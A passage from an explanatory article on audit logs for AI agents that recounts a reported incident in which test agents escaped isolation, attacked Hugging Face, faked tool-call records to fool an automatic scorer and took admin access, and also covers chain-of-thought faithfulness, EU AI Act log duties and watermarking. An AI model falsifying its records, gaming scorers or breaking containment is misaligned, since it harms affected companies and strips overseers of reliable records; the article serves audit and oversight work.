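The witness that the article presents as the remedy for missing records protects only the records it has already counted. If the shop rewrites record 2 at 11:30, the witness will store the hash of the altered chain at noon. A refund that the harness never logged is also missing from the witness's count. To find it, the accountant needs a list made by someone else, such as the payment company's list of refunds, and has to check that each refund on it has a record.

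A hash chain preserves false records as well as true ones. If the harness logs "manager approves $240" because a customer said so, the hash will be correct even if the manager never approved it.

### The Hugging Face investigation

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. The agents that broke into it came from OpenAI, which was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. No single organisation had a complete record of what they did:

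| | Main records | What they showed | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face** | its own platform logs; some of the agents' logs | about 17,600 actions over five days | who was running the agents |
| **OpenAI** | security alerts; files the agents had stored elsewhere | that its own agents were probably responsible | any link to Hugging Face until July 20 |
| **METR and Redwood Research** | about 1,300 agent transcripts; a copy of the agents' main message board | about 1,200 agents, 70,000 messages and files | the time of each action; events after July 13 |

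Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, when it still didn't know which model was behind the attack. Its staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 logged events with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the material because it contained real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open model, and ran it on their own machines. The analysis took hours instead of days, and running the model locally kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

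A later timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes, groups about 17,600 actions into some 6,280 clusters. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. These logs provided most of the timeline's detail, and the company matched their entries against its own platform logs. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* reports that the company called reconstruction by hand "impractical".

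#### How two investigations became one

According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems on July 19, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. Nothing linked the activity to Hugging Face until the next day, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account in its own investigation. So the link depended on a few identifiers that happened to survive in both companies' records. If each request had carried an identifier for the agent and its operator, Hugging Face could have asked OpenAI about the requests much earlier.

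OpenAI also had relevant records before the attack. On June 27 its responders linked suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a software repository as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. According to the report, incident response leaders didn't grasp the message board's significance at the time. A better log wouldn't have changed that unless someone who understood it had also seen it.

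#### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to examine how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers their six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board had joined the attack.

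At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they raised concerns about what this selection left out, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main board, some of which were also in the first set.

To test whether this was enough, they took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. The accountant's comparison with the payment company's list works the same way.

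Missing fields caused trouble throughout:

- **Time.** The transcripts had no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.
- **Agent.** The agents chose their own names. Until the third visit, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, when it was part of an agent's name.
- **Permission.** Agents took assignments from other agents on the board and may have treated them as instructions. Nobody with authority had approved any of it.

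Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. One of these agents missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One described an agent's deceptive change request to Hugging Face without making clear that it was malicious.

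GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. The investigators didn't catch it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed a lie.

#### Records that the agents had falsified

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, the record of a tool call was false from the start because an agent had made it show something other than what had run. The agents did this to mislead an automatic scorer that they expected to read the transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

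A hash chain wouldn't have exposed these entries, because they were already false when the system stored them. The remedy is to have a system the agent doesn't control record the action, such as the server that receives the request.

Agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted the message board by July 19, the day before OpenAI copied the board. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that the agents altered old messages, but can't rule it out. If a hash of the board's contents had been stored elsewhere on July 13, they could have checked whether anything written by then was later changed.

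#### What stayed unknown

A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment around the start of July 12, and the investigators don't know why. They also can't rule out a small contribution from models other than the two they identified.

Other questions stayed open because OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to exclude the agents' use of message boards since May, their later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. The investigators couldn't query OpenAI's systems directly and had to request each dataset. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they write that nothing important to their conclusions was removed except where the report notes it. They add that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this influenced some decisions about wording and redaction.

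An outsider with unusually good access can therefore still depend on the operator for what there is to examine. California has since sued OpenAI over the incident. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, citing NBC News, reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but made only 27 public. Readers could not have checked this allegation from OpenAI's published reports; they would have needed an incident count held by someone other than OpenAI.

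### Can an auditor rely on recorded reasoning?

Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many of them were already convinced that their tasks were impossible. Hugging Face could see what the agents took, while METR could also read their *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it acts.

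OpenAI's view also changed. The company says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first treated the incident as mainly a security problem, and later understood it as models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Much of the evidence for the later view is the reasoning in the transcripts, so it matters whether that reasoning is reliable.

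A model's stated reasoning may not be the reason it acted. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, an auditor reading the explanation would not have learned that the hint had changed the answer. Newer models may do better or worse.

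The reasoning in the Hugging Face case looks more trustworthy than that because so much of it was incriminating. Agents wrote openly about faking their transcripts, apparently assuming that the scorer wouldn't read their reasoning. An agent that expected an auditor to read its reasoning might write something else. This is a reason to record a model's reasoning without rewarding or punishing the model for what the reasoning contains.

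The returns agent's record should therefore keep the agent's reasoning separate from the approval that authorises the payment, which comes from the manager's login. A line in the reasoning such as "The manager has approved this" shows at most what the model had concluded.

An auditor can test a stated reason with a counterfactual replay only if the model is still available, so a version number in the log is much less useful once nobody can run that version. Wijk and colleagues couldn't query the research model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated and locked it after the incident.

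### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has three main provisions on logs, which all apply to *high-risk* systems. Such systems include AI used for hiring, grading exams, assessing creditworthiness and controlling borders, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products.

- **Article 12** requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.
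- **Article 19** requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months.
- **Article 26** places the same minimum on *deployers*, the organisations that use the system, for logs under their control.

Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the six-month minimum.

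These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), they will now apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Act specifies log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Their logs must cover the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems have to work out which events to log for the purposes in Article 12. None of the three articles mentions a hash chain or an outside witness, so a provider could comply with a log that it alone holds and could rewrite.

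The returns agent probably isn't high-risk, since paying refunds isn't on the list. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules may not cover the internal model that OpenAI holds mainly responsible for the attack. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market.

### Technical standards

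Standards bodies are working on some of the details the Act leaves open. A draft of ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging, came out in 2025. OpenTelemetry is meant for monitoring software, but an auditor also needs to know what authority the agent acted under.

Other schemes are aimed more directly at agents. AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, now requires tamper-evident runtime logs, according to Kuan, who would benefit if more companies needed them. Help Net Security also mentions AARM, a Cloud Security Alliance model that includes receipts for an agent's actions. Kuan's package gives an assessor a file to check but doesn't certify compliance with any of these schemes.

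A common format would have made the Hugging Face investigation easier, because the two companies could have searched each other's records for the same fields. But whatever the format, investigators can't look up a permission that the harness never recorded.

### Full logs hold personal data and secrets

The input field is the most useful part of an audit record but also the most dangerous to keep, because the log is long-lived and several outsiders may read it. For order 5512, the field contains the customer's name, address and messages, and perhaps a password that a tool returned by mistake.

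Kuan's package never stores raw arguments. It keeps a hash of each value and a redacted summary. It redacts by looking for common patterns, such as card numbers and access keys, so it misses private information that follows no pattern, such as "please don't let my husband see the refund". Redaction also makes auditing harder. In Zhu and Pu's tests, models almost never found the faulty step once the contents of a trace had been redacted.

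A company can instead keep the input in a separate encrypted store and put only its hash in the chain:

```
record 3
  action:      issue_refund(ret_k4x9), $240
  permission:  manager's approval, 11:02
  input:       H(secret 3, input text) = 5d90
               text in restricted store, delete after 12 months
```

An auditor with a good reason can request the text and check it against the hash. When the year is up, the shop deletes the text and secret 3. The chain still passes every check because record 3 hasn't changed.

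Without the random secret, anyone could check whether a field held a particular phone number by hashing that number and comparing the result with the stored hash, or could find the number by trying every possible one.

After the customer's text is deleted, the accountant can still confirm that a refund was made with the manager's approval, but not what the customer wrote. How long to keep the text depends on how late a dispute can arise. Data protection law generally forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires, so the possibility that somebody might ask about it is a weak reason to keep it forever.

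### When only the text survives

Sometimes an auditor has no log, for example when somebody has pasted an answer from several agents into a report and the operator has deleted or withheld the records. For such cases, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose hiding a signal in the wording that identifies which agent wrote it.

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a score and choosing among the likely ones. In this system, each agent has its own secret key, which shifts the scores very slightly in a pattern that depends on the key and the preceding words. A reader wouldn't normally notice. An auditor who holds all the keys can calculate how well token j fits the pattern of agent a, written x_j(a), and average this over w tokens from position t:

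f(t, a) = (x_t(a) + x_{t+1}(a) + … + x_{t+w−1}(a)) / w.

The agent with the highest average probably wrote that stretch. The auditor marks a boundary wherever the agent with the highest average changes.

Nian and colleagues tested this on conversations between agents arranged in a star, a chain or a tree, and on the Who&When transcripts with the agents' names removed and the boundaries between messages shuffled or merged. They report that the method identified authors accurately without harming text quality.

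The method works only if every agent added its signal as it wrote the text, which requires each operator's cooperation. The auditor must also be trustworthy, because anyone who holds the key could imitate an agent. A short message such as "Refund issued" probably has too few tokens to average. From a longer email, the accountant could learn that the refund agent wrote it, but not whether the manager approved the payment.
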